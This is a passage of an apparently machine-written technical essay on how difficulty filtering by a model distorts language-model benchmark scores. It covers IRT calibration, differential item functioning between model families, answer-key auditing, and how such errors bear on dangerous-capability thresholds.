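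In *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call selection internal if it depends on answers to the test itself, and external if it depends on something collected separately, such as a pupil's level of education. Model-based filtering is internal because it depends on the filter model's answers. Keeping those answers in the data would make the selection harmless, but benchmark makers delete them.

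Keeping the filter model's answers to discarded items isn't quite enough in practice. Each discarded item has only one recorded answer, a correct one, and an analyst who estimates each item's difficulty separately can fit that answer perfectly by treating the item as infinitely easy. The item then provides no information about the filter model's ability, so the ability estimate still depends only on the retained items, all of which the model answered incorrectly. To use the discarded items, analysts need either an assumed distribution of difficulties across the pool or other models' answers to a sample of them.

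In subdomain A, for example, the filter model solved 788 of the 1,000 candidates. With the right distribution of difficulties, that result gives an ability estimate of 2, which is the true value. The model scores zero on the 212 retained items, so those items alone give no finite estimate.

Benchmarks whose writers revise a question until the model fails fit this scheme less well. The writers choose what to write next after seeing the model's mistakes, so later versions are not drawn from the same pool as earlier ones. A full log of attempts would still help, but analysts would have to model how the questions changed.

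### If only the retained items remain

Most published benchmarks contain only the retained items. IRT can still calibrate these items soundly from other models' answers if, for a given ability and item difficulty, a model's chance of solving an item does not depend on whether the filter model failed it. Filtering then makes the test harder by changing the number of items at each difficulty, but IRT can handle this because a model's chance of solving an item of a given difficulty stays the same.

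The analyst must leave the filter model out. Its recorded answers are all wrong because of the filter rule, and the curve can fit an unbroken run of wrong answers only if ability is infinitely low. Truong and Koyejo explain that analysts can keep such estimates finite by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are rare. The filter model's estimate would still be far too low.

Including the filter model can also shift the other models' ability estimates. If 19 models average 0 and the filter model is estimated at -6, the new average is -0.3, and resetting it to zero raises the other 19 by 0.3. The same caution applies to every model on a filtering panel. Under a lenient rule, the panel models' records include some correct answers, but they are not ordinary test results because the rule excluded certain combinations of answers.

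Rerunning the filter model would give an unbiased estimate of its ability only if its original failures were due to item difficulty and chance. If some came from lasting weaknesses specific to that model, the estimate would still be too low.

Makers who have lost the discarded items can still help by publishing how many there were in each subject. With one filter model and one attempt, each surviving item represents, on average, 1 + exp(filter model's ability - difficulty) candidates of the same difficulty. These numbers must add up to the size of the pool, which gives:

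filter model's ability = ln(number discarded / sum of exp(-difficulty) over the retained items)

For subdomain A, this returns an ability of 2.0. Weighting each retained item by the number of candidates it represents then gives the new model a score of 78.8%, the same as on the full pool. But the calculation is fragile because a third of the reconstructed pool depends on the six easiest retained items, each of which represents about 56 candidates. A strict panel might leave no easy items, and weighting cannot restore them.

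### If related models share the filter model's weaknesses

Calibration on retained items fails when the other models' answers depend on why the filter model failed. In the earlier chemistry and law example, the model from the filter model's family scored 26% on the 300 retained chemistry items, while the model from another family scored 50%.

The ratio of sole successes gives the estimated gap in ability between the two models. On average, only the outside model is right on 91.8 of the retained chemistry items, and only the related model on 19.8. The ratio of 4.6 corresponds to a gap of 1.5 units in favour of the outside model. On the full chemistry pool, the two models had equal scores and the gap was zero. It is also zero on the retained law items, where the family had no special weakness. The apparent difference in chemistry ability under IRT is therefore an effect of the filter.

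More data of the same kind would not help. Extra items chosen by the same filter would exploit the same mixture of weaknesses. Adding models from the filter model's family would make the items that exploit that family's weaknesses look harder for all models, so models from other families would seem to do surprisingly well on them.

There is good evidence that such family effects exist and last. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, split models from five families, including Llama and Qwen, into two halves with no model owner in common. After adjusting for several abilities at once, they found that the same items tended to favour the same families in both halves. The study used ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU, so it does not show how strongly a filter concentrates these effects.

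*Models* suggests a check that would be impossible with people, who remember questions they have seen. A language model can answer the same item many times from a fresh start, so analysts can estimate its success rate on each item directly. They can then test whether one ability per model and one difficulty per item explain all the success rates. In the chemistry example, this test would show that they don't. But most of the items on which the outside family is weaker are among the 700 the filter discarded, and no analysis of the retained items can restore them.

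### Comparing a model's abilities in two subjects

If analysts calibrate each subject separately, they cannot tell from the ability scores whether a model is better at chemistry than at law, even if every calibration is perfect, because each subject's scale has its own arbitrary zero. A recent example is *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which divides two benchmarks into 53 parts by language and subject and calibrates each part separately. This produces 53 scales for every version of the item response curve it tries.

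Suppose X has an ability of 2 in both A and B, while Y has 2 in A and 1.7 in B. If we add 1 to both models' abilities in B and to the difficulty of every item in B, neither model's chance of answering any item correctly changes, so the two versions would produce the same data. Yet X is equally good at both subjects in the original version and better at B in the shifted one.

The data show that X leads Y by 0.3 in B and ties with Y in A. This supports the claim that X has a relative strength in B compared with Y, but not that X is better at B than at A. If the items in one subject separate the models more sharply than the items in the other, even comparing the sizes of the gaps requires a common unit.

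Setting the average ability to zero in both subjects assumes that the models are, on average, equally good at both. A model with an estimated ability of 0.5 in chemistry and 0.2 in law is further above its competitors in chemistry, but if every model is much better at law, this model may be stronger in law as well.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models, many of which were scored on several of the benchmarks. Even with this overlap, the method assumes that each model has a single general ability that applies to every benchmark. The scale is useful for comparing models overall, but an analyst studying how a model's abilities differ between subjects can't start by assuming they are equal.

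The full candidate pool can also serve as the zero point of the scale. If the discarded items remain in the data, analysts can estimate what every model would have scored on the full pool in each subject. In the example, this returns the new model to 78.8% in both A and B, which undoes the shift caused by filtering. It doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between the original pools, so if the chemists wrote easier questions than the lawyers, the restored scores will still favour chemistry.

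To compare a model's ability across subjects, analysts need an anchor from outside the models' answers. They could give the same items to practising chemists and lawyers and set zero at the average expert's ability in each subject. A model at 0.8 in chemistry and -0.4 in law would then be above the typical chemist and below the typical lawyer. This comparison is meaningful but depends on whom the analysts recruit. Recruiting professors of chemistry and newly qualified lawyers would make the model look worse at chemistry.

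Filtering can also distort the expert anchor. Language models may share weaknesses that people lack, and a filter that keeps the items one model fails will favour items that expose those weaknesses. Experts would then seem further ahead of the models than they are across the whole field, especially in subjects where such items make up much of the retained set. Giving experts a random sample of the unfiltered candidate pool would avoid this.

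Another anchor is the time a skilled person needs for a task. An analyst could compare the length of the chemistry tasks and the law tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This comparison suits long practical tasks better than short factual questions, whose answers an expert either knows or doesn't. It also assumes that an hour of work is equally demanding in both fields. If a filter has removed the hour-long tasks that models usually complete, the model will look weaker at hour-long tasks than it is. Expert scores and task times can both give the zero a clear meaning, but choosing between them is partly a decision about what "better at chemistry than at law" should mean.

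### Several abilities in one score

A separate scale for each subject still assumes that a single ability explains the answers in that subject. A chemistry question may require a long calculation as well as chemical knowledge. If the filter model is strong at calculation, it will remove many of the calculation questions, and the remaining questions will require a different mix of the two skills. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't correct this, because what the test measures has changed.

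Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities for each model and how much each question depends on each ability. *BenchMIRT*, from the research institute Ai2, applied it in September 2026 to 100 models, 16 benchmarks and over 34,000 questions. It found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety, without using information about what each benchmark was meant to test. The same two appeared whenever the analysis was repeated from scratch.

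Some benchmarks did not measure quite what their labels suggest. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually group with safety tests, depended much more on general reasoning than on safety. Scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, also depended more on reasoning. Models that reasoned better scored lower on it, because Ai2 counted refusing or failing to give the dangerous knowledge as the desired result. HarmBench combined requests for harmful help, where scores tracked safety, with copyright questions, where scores tracked safety much less.

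These results show that one score can combine different abilities, but they don't show that models have only two abilities. Ten of the 16 benchmarks tested safety and the other six tested reasoning, so a split between safety and reasoning was likely to dominate. Zheng and Yang instead chose the number of dimensions that best predicted held-out answers on a single benchmark. That number was 128 for MMLU and either 32 or 64 for MMLU-Pro, depending on which half of the data they used. Many of these dimensions probably have no simple meaning, but they make it harder to believe that one number captures every systematic pattern in a model's answers.

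### Too few models

A benchmark with thousands of items may still have too few models for calibration. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding items mainly improved the estimates of model ability, while adding models mainly improved the estimates of item parameters. Takayama and Shimizu note that asking one model the same question repeatedly can reduce noise but doesn't provide another independent test-taker.

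The standard error of an item's difficulty can be calculated from the curve. If the item has a discrimination of 1 and *n* models attempt it, each with a chance *p* of success, the standard error is about 1 / √(n × p × (1 - p)). This is the best case, because it assumes the analyst knows every model's ability exactly. The table gives the best-case error for several values of *n*. For comparison, neighbouring difficulty levels in the A and B example are 2 units apart.

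| Answers per item | Standard error if *p* is 50% | Standard error if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| 19 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 114 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The first two rows describe data on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test by Phan and colleagues. The data come from a Stanford database of benchmark results, whose answer table for HLE covers 19 models and 1,792 of the 2,500 public items. Only 39% of the cells are filled, so the average item has 7.4 answers instead of 19. With so few answers, the formula is only a rough guide and is often too optimistic. If seven models each have a 10% chance of answering an item correctly, all seven fail it 48% of the time, and its difficulty then has no finite estimate.

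Model abilities can be estimated more precisely than item difficulties. A model with answers to 39% of the items has about 700 answers, enough to estimate its ability with a standard error of about 0.1 if the difficulties were known. An overall ranking of models from this table could therefore be fairly precise even though the individual difficulty estimates are not. Splitting the items by subject would quickly reduce that precision.

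The HLE table illustrates several other problems too:

- None of the six filter models is in it, as a sound calibration requires. But seven of the 19 entries are later models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies that made the filter models, and may share their weaknesses.
- The top entry is an ensemble that draws on several models' answers. Its answers are not independent of theirs.
- DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash have scores of exactly zero. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a close relative of the first, scores 24.1%, so the zeros may reflect missing or faulty records more than low ability.
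- The answers come from two separate collections. Takayama and Shimizu found that MMLU abilities shifted systematically between two sources that tested models in different ways.

Plain averages are not a safe alternative to IRT. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) shows that they can produce very misleading rankings when models answer different items and the items vary widely in difficulty. The HLE table meets both conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 16.5% in it, compared with its published 21.6% on the full benchmark. IRT can in principle correct for which items each model attempted, but here it would have to rely on very uncertain difficulty estimates.

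Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much such conditions matter. They simulated answer tables using item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, then ran four estimation methods on them. Because the data were simulated, they knew the true values in all 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable item values and model rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

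Filtered benchmarks are likely to combine these problems. Weak models fail almost every item and so add little information, and the models that can solve some items are often a small group from a few companies.

Large leaderboards offer many more models, though fewer distinct ones than their entry counts suggest. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated all 14,042 MMLU items with 1,000 open-model entries. Difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the entries correlated at 0.99. But the entries included only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of family and size. Both halves therefore contained many of the same families, and a weakness common to one family would affect both sets of difficulties. The correlation shows that the estimates are stable for this population of models, but not that they would hold for a new family.

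### Finding wrong answer keys

Calibration can also help find the answer-key errors that filtering concentrates. Stronger models should be more likely than weaker ones to match the official answer on a sound item, so if they are less likely to match it, the key may be wrong.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* turns this idea into a score. It adds two values to the usual curve, a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key:

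P(match) = floor + (ceiling - floor) / (1 + exp(-a(ability - difficulty)))

The method first estimates the models' abilities from items that agree with the overall ranking. It then fits each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1, so that matches with the answer key become more common as ability rises, and once with a ceiling of 0, so that they become rarer. It flags the item if the second fit explains the answers better.

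The study used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those whose best answer was a matter of opinion, 95% had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by summarising several strong models' judgments, so the figure partly measures agreement among strong models. Human checks of a simpler method support this result. According to *Models*, Truong and colleagues flagged items whose results conflicted with those on the rest of the test, and experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious items in a benchmark were invalid.

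The results depend on how many models are in the panel. This table gives the share of wrong labels among the 100 most suspicious items as the panel shrinks. The last row uses a simpler score, the number of the ten strongest models that disagree with the answer key.

| Number of models | 114 | 57 | 29 | 15 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRT score | 98% | 97% | 90% | 85% | 71% |
| Disagreement among the top ten | 89% | 88% | 86% | 85% | 75% |

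Finding errors in a filtered benchmark is harder than these figures suggest. On some items with correct keys, weak models guess at random while strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong option. The answers look just like those to an item with a wrong key, and a difficulty filter keeps both kinds of item. The paper therefore treats a flag as a reason to review an item, not as proof of an error. With only about seven answers per item, as in the HLE table, an analyst would probably do as well by asking experts to start with the items where the best models' answers differ from the official one.

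## Testing items for bias against a model family

Calibration gives each item one difficulty for all models. If an item is harder for one model family than for equally able models from other families, no single difficulty is right for both groups. Psychometricians call such a difference between equally able groups *differential item functioning* (DIF). The main worry here is that a filter has kept items biased against the filter model's own family.

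A gap in raw scores is not evidence of differential item functioning (DIF). Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from *impact*, a difference in results caused by a difference in ability between groups. Suppose weak models from two families both solve an item 40% of the time, and strong models from both solve it 80% of the time. If four fifths of one family's models are strong and one fifth of the other's are, the families score 72% and 48% on the item, and the 24-point gap is entirely impact.

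Differential item functioning (DIF) doesn't prove that an item is unfair. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls it a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias, because an item may show DIF when it requires a second skill that the test is also meant to measure.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The oldest common test uses only counts. The analyst sorts models into bands by total score, compares two groups of models within each band, and combines the results. The *focal group* may be at a disadvantage, and the *reference group* is the comparison. To test whether a filter harms the filter model's own family, the analyst makes that family the focal group and all other families the reference group. These terms can be confusing because benchmark papers often call the filter model itself the "reference model".

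Suppose 150 models attempt one item, with these results:

| Ability band | Other families, right | Other families, wrong | Filter model's family, right | Filter model's family, wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 2.25 |
| Upper | 40 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 2.67 |

In the lower band, the odds of a right answer are 30 to 20 for the other families and 10 to 15 for the filter model's family, so the first odds are 2.25 times the second. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate combines the bands, each containing 75 models:

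common odds ratio = (30 × 15/75 + 40 × 10/75) / (20 × 10/75 + 10 × 15/75) = 11.33 / 4.67 = 2.43

At equal ability, models from other families have about 2.4 times the odds of solving this item. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing company, converts the ratio to a scale that is symmetric around zero:

delta = -2.35 × ln(2.43) = -2.1

A negative delta means the item is harder for the focal group. According to Briggs, ETS treats a delta of less than 1 in either direction as negligible, 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and more than 1.5 as large, so this item's delta is large.

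The classes depend on statistical significance as well as effect size, as *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?* explains. The 95% interval for this odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 5.0. The item would belong in the top class only if the whole interval lay above 1.53, where the negligible range ends. It therefore counts as moderate, and moving it up would take about 365 models in the same proportions. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for the top class often misses DIF even in large samples.

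The test for any DIF at all is less strict, and it flags this item with a p-value of about 0.02. But if a benchmark had 1,000 items with no DIF, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 50, so an analyst has to correct for the number of tests.

### Logistic regression and the likelihood-ratio test

The Mantel-Haenszel test assumes that the disadvantage is about the same at every level of ability, which is called *uniform* DIF. In *non-uniform* DIF it varies, so an item might hurt only the weaker models of a family. Logistic regression can test for both. The analyst fits this equation to the answers to one item:

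log-odds of a right answer = b0 + b1 × ability + b2 × group + b3 × ability × group

Here *ability* can be the total score, and *group* is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. The analyst fits the equation with only the first two terms, then adds the group term, then the last term. A clear improvement in fit from the group term indicates uniform DIF, and a further improvement from the last term indicates non-uniform DIF. For the item above, the group term improves the fit by 5.9, which exceeds the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The last term adds almost nothing, because odds ratios of 2.25 and 2.67 are too close to tell apart with so few models.

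The IRT likelihood-ratio test replaces the total score with an ability estimated from the item response curve. The analyst fits all the answers twice. In one fit, the studied item has the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups, and in the other each group has its own values. The test statistic is:

2 × (log-likelihood with separate values - log-likelihood with shared values)

If the item has no differential item functioning (DIF), the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. A difference in difficulty alone is uniform DIF, and a difference in discrimination is non-uniform DIF. The test uses the data better than coarse bands do, but it has the same problems as any calibration with few models.

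### Anchor items and purification

All three tests match models by ability, which is estimated from their answers to other items. If those items are biased too, the analyst will match the wrong models. Analysts usually address this by using *anchor items*, which they assume are free of bias, to put both groups on one scale.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that a biased anchor can make fair items look biased. If five items shift the focal group's log-odds by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, the first three are fair and the last two favour the group. An analyst who uses the fifth as the anchor assumes that it is fair. The first three then seem to disadvantage the group by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2, while the group's estimated ability rises by 0.8. Both accounts predict exactly the same answers, so more data of the same kind could not show which is correct.

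Analysts who don't know which items are fair often start with all of them and *purify* the set. They test every item, remove those that show DIF, re-estimate ability from the rest, and repeat until the selection stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable selection may still contain biased anchors. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that purification does not guarantee valid p-values or confidence intervals. One reason is that analysts use the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the items.

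Zwick found that purification improves detection when most DIF runs in one direction, but can worsen detection when the DIF is balanced. A filter should produce DIF mainly against one family, which seems to favour purification. But the filter can also affect most of the items, in which case purification may fail completely.

### Losses shared by every item

Suppose a filter has lowered one family's log-odds by the same amount on every retained item. The item response curve depends only on ability minus difficulty, so the loss can belong to either:

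ability - (difficulty + loss) = (ability - loss) - difficulty

With a loss of 0.8, a model of ability 1.5 has a 43% chance of answering an item of difficulty 1 correctly, instead of 62%. A model of ability 0.7 from another family also has a 43% chance. The two get the same scores on every retained item, so an analyst matches them as equals and finds no DIF. No DIF test on the retained items can detect that the filter has made the first model look much weaker than it is.

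*Multi-Group Regularized Gaussian Variational Estimation* (Lyu, Wang and Xu, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in tests taken by people. Its method selects the explanation with the fewest biased items, so anchor items don't have to be chosen in advance. It works poorly if more than half of the items have DIF in the same direction.

Real losses would vary from item to item, and DIF tests would detect that variation but not the average loss. Suppose half of the candidate items suit the filter model's family and raise its log-odds of a correct answer by 1, while the other half lower them by 1. If the filter model's ability equals the items' difficulty, it solves 73% of the first kind and 27% of the second. After removing the items it solves in one attempt, only 27% of those left suit the family, and the average effect on the family's log-odds has fallen from 0 to -0.46.

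An analyst who assumes that the effects average zero will subtract the 0.46 from the family's ability. Of the retained items, 27% will then seem to favour the family by 1.46 and 73% to hurt it by 0.54. Another common approach treats the median item as fair, which is worse because the harmful 73% then look unbiased and the other 27% seem to favour the family by 2. Removing that 27% as biased would leave only items that hurt the family.

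### Comparing retained items with random candidates

Measuring the average loss requires items that the filter did not choose. Benchmark makers could set aside a random sample of candidates in each subdomain before filtering, and keep it whatever the filter model answers. They would then test models that took no part in the filtering, several from the filter model's family and several from others, on both the random sample and the retained items. For each subdomain:

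loss caused by the filter = ability gap on retained items - ability gap on random candidates

The gap here is the other families' average ability minus that of the filter model's family. The random candidate items only have to represent the pool, even if some show differential item functioning (DIF), because the goal is to test whether filtering changed the gap.

The earlier chemistry and law example shows what the makers would see. The expected scores are:

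| Items | Chemistry, filter model's family | Chemistry, other family | Law, filter model's family | Law, other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 26% | 50% | 26% | 26% |
| Discarded | 89% | 79% | 89% | 89% |
| Random candidates | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Comparison with the ability gaps calculated earlier shows that the filter put its own model family at a 1.5-unit disadvantage in chemistry and at no disadvantage in law. Pooling the subjects would have made the disadvantage look smaller and hidden that it was all in chemistry.

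Discarded items can replace a random sample, but they need careful handling because the filter removed the items its model solved, which tend to suit that model's family. In the table, the family leads by ten points on the discarded chemistry items, so comparing them directly with the retained items would exaggerate the family's loss. The benchmark's makers can avoid this by weighting each set by its share of the pool. With weights of 30% for retained items and 70% for discarded ones, both families score 70% on the whole pool.

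A small random sample can reveal only large losses. With 200 random items, the difference between two models that each solve 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points if their answers are independent. Testing more models helps, though less if they are all closely related.

### Near-tied models in five benchmarks

The largest study of DIF between model families shows how much family effects can matter, although it did not make this comparison. Zheng and Yang asked whether models with nearly equal scores would stay in the same order if the benchmark contained only items with little family DIF. They used MMLU, MMLU-Pro, WinoGrande, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and HellaSwag (in which models choose the most plausible ending for a short description). They had data on 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark and used the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families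 for the DIF analysis.

Most of these models were variants that different people had uploaded. Zheng and Yang used the owner split and ability adjustment described earlier, choosing items with the models in one half of the split and scoring the models in the other half on them. Within each subject and difficulty level, they kept the 50% of items with the smallest differences between families, then weighted these to preserve the original mix. They purified the selection over three rounds.

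They then looked at pairs of models that came from different families and uploaders and had full scores within one percentage point of each other. Any shorter test will reverse the order of some of these pairs by chance, so they also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same length and composition as the low-DIF set. The "excess" in the table is the reversal rate for the low-DIF items minus the rate for the median random subset, in percentage points. The last column repeats the analysis with a different statistical adjustment for ability.

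| Benchmark | Rank correlation with full test | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Excess | Excess, other adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | .924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BBH | .915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | .930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | .948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
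| WinoGrande | .900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | -0.9 | 2.7 |

The overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations from .900 to .948. But in four of the benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of near-tied pairs reversed, far more than on random items. A rate of 50% would mean that the low-DIF order was unrelated to the published one, and MMLU-Pro comes close to that rate. WinoGrande showed no reliable excess of reversals under either adjustment.

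Family differences explain only part of the increase in reversals. In the four benchmarks, near-tied models from the same family also reversed order about ten percentage points more often on low-DIF items than on random items, so choosing low-DIF items must change something else about the test. For pairs from different families, the increase was larger by a further 6.7 to 18.0 points, and this difference is the better estimate of the family effect. The increase also extended beyond near ties. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed on low-DIF items, compared with 4.5% on random items.

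No model family consistently gained from being scored on the low-DIF items. Gemma models gained an average of 2.0 points on MMLU but lost 0.5 on HellaSwag. A user therefore can't correct a leaderboard by adding a fixed number of points to one family's scores.

### Filtered and unfiltered benchmarks

Filtering does not appear to be the main source of family DIF, because filtered benchmarks do not consistently have the largest excess. MMLU, which was not filtered by difficulty, had an excess of 24.4 points. HellaSwag and WinoGrande are both adversarially filtered, but one had an excess of 19.5 points and the other had none. Families can evidently differ on particular items for reasons unrelated to a filter, such as their training data.

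The age of the filters is another likely reason. WinoGrande's filter used RoBERTa, and HellaSwag used BERT to pick wrong endings that were hard to reject. None of the five families descends from either model. In the ranking experiments of Phang and colleagues, filtering penalized models that shared the filter model's pretrained base, so there is little reason to expect these old filters to disadvantage Llama or Qwen in particular. If the filters still make the items harder for all modern families alike, this would not appear as family DIF.

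Other adversarial datasets have lost much of their effect as models changed. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) used IRT to compare people and models on four sets of questions written or chosen to be hard for models. TrickMe was the most adversarial set in 2020 but became much less so over the next four years. On two others, skilled models have outperformed skilled people since 2022. These results concern models in general rather than model families, but they fit the idea that a filter's effect fades.

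MMLU-Pro is a better test because three of the study's families, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, had models on its filter panel. It also had the largest excess. Under the second adjustment, its lead over MMLU grew from 4 to 14 points, which a penalty from the filter could produce. But MMLU-Pro also has new questions and more answer options, and its result comes from only 308 pairs. Gemma models scored 0.3 points lower on MMLU-Pro's low-DIF items, although removing items biased against them should have raised their scores. The evidence that the filter had an effect is therefore weak.

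The study's method also has the limitation described above. Zheng and Yang estimated ability from each benchmark's own items and made the family effects on each item sum to zero. A loss that affected a family equally on all items would therefore count as lower ability, and the low-DIF half would preserve it. WinoGrande's result shows no unusual sensitivity to the choice of items, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's filter was fair to every family. WinoGrande also has only 1,267 items, so a one-point gap is about 13 answers and even random subsets reversed a third of the pairs.

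### Bias or a real difference in skills

Zheng and Yang acknowledge that apparent DIF may reflect real differences in several abilities, citing *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a chemistry test has 50 recall questions and 50 calculations. Family X solves 70% of the recall questions and 50% of the calculations, while family Y solves 50% of the recall questions and 70% of the calculations. Both score 60%. An analyst who matches models by total score will find DIF against X on the calculations and against Y on the recall questions, even though models with equal recall and calculation skills have the same chance of solving each item.

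Wallin and Huang express this as an average over the abilities that a single score combines:

P(right given score and group) = ∫ P(right given abilities) × p(abilities given score and group) d(abilities)

For a fair item, the first factor is the same for both groups, but the result still differs if the groups reach the same score with different mixtures of skills.

Zheng and Yang adjust for up to 128 dimensions, which should remove much of this effect, but they do not claim to remove all of it. They tried to replace the low-DIF items with others that required nearly the same mixture of abilities. Under a strict definition of "nearly the same", the items they could replace carried only 0.2% of the scoring weight in MMLU-Pro and 0.007% in MMLU. They therefore could not test whether the reversals would persist if the mixture of abilities stayed the same.

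An item's wording may not show whether it is biased either. Zheng and Yang cite Maeda and Lu (2025), *Finding words associated with DIF*, for the warning that words associated with DIF may belong to a subdomain the test is meant to cover. If chemical terms predict DIF against a family, that family may be worse at chemistry. Zheng and Yang's own data give some support for this. They identified the subjects or tasks in which each family did unusually well or badly in one half of the data, and the direction was the same in the other half in 58 of 60 checks. Yet when two language models labelled 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar low-DIF items for features such as quantitative reasoning or factual knowledge, no feature was reliably more common among the high-DIF items. The labels were broad, so this doesn't rule out narrower differences in content.

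This objection is strong against calling a single item biased, but much weaker against the comparison with random candidates. Suppose a model from family Y filters the chemistry test above with one attempt per item. It removes 35 calculations and 25 recall questions, leaving 15 calculations and 25 recall questions. If models' successes within each skill are independent, X now scores 62.5% and Y 57.5%. The filter has turned a tie into a five-point gap because the families differ in their skills, even though no item is unfair. If the original pool had the right balance of recall and calculation, the filtered score misrepresents the families, whether or not we call the cause bias.

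### Answer formats

Some differences between models that look like differences in skill come from the format of the answers. In Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, the analysis needed no family labels. They placed 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items on a two-dimensional map, using a latent space model:

log-odds of a right answer = model's overall level + item's easiness - distance between model and item

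A model does better on items close to it than its overall level predicts. Nearby items often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". On Web of Lies, a task with 250 questions about who is telling the truth, the model BgGPT correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and missed all 128 whose answer was "No", while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite.

A filter would exaggerate this difference. If BgGPT were the filter model and gave the same answers again, only the 128 "No" questions would remain. Hebrew-Gemma's score would rise from 51% to 100%, and BgGPT's would fall from 49% to zero. Neither score would be good evidence of reasoning ability. A benchmark maker could prevent both results by balancing the correct answers after filtering.

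Correcting the scores statistically is riskier, because the adjustment can remove real skill along with the bias it was meant to correct. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendency to do better on certain answers. Two models, one based on Phi and the other on DeepSeek, differed by only 14 right answers in total but disagreed on 2,158 items. Removing the estimated effect moved the Phi-based model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek-based model from 344th to 97th. In a separate experiment with 17 models, the same kind of adjustment reduced the rankings' correlation with those produced by another scoring method from .98 to .88.

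### Translated items

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applied anchor-based DIF tests with language versions of a test as the groups. About 100 models took every version. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. On average, 48.3% of the remaining items showed DIF relative to English on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, and 31.8% did on Global MMLU. On Global MMLU, the rate ranged from 21% to 69% across languages and was highest for Swahili.

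Across both benchmarks, an item's chance of being answered correctly changed by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points for items with significant DIF. Item difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in subjects such as business and the humanities. A benchmark maker who filters only the English version and then translates the remaining items therefore can't assume the filter has the same effect in every language or subject.

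With about 100 models, the standard error of a difference in difficulty between two languages is at best about 0.3, well below the average shifts of 1.14 on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. A large public leaderboard therefore has enough models for DIF tests of this kind. The percentages may still be too high, because the tests treat models as independent, while many leaderboard models are variants of the same few originals. The percentages also exclude any loss that a translation causes equally on every item, because the anchor items would become harder by the same amount and the analysis would count the loss as lower ability in that language.

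## What filtered benchmarks do to dangerous-capability thresholds

An eight-point error in one subject does limited harm on a leaderboard, but it can do more when a developer uses the score to decide what safeguards a model needs. A *dangerous-capability threshold* is the level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as blocking certain requests or restricting who may use the model. Most of these thresholds concern biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

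The errors described below are mostly derived rather than observed. The published descriptions of WMDP and LABBench2, two public tests relevant to these thresholds, mention no difficulty filter. The errors would arise if a developer set a threshold on a benchmark filtered by difficulty.

### Scores in safety frameworks

Developers usually define a threshold in words and use test scores as evidence. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

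Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives numerical thresholds for "notable capability" on its automated tests. The first three tests in the card's table relate to CB-1 and the last two to CB-2.

| Test | Mark for notable capability | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
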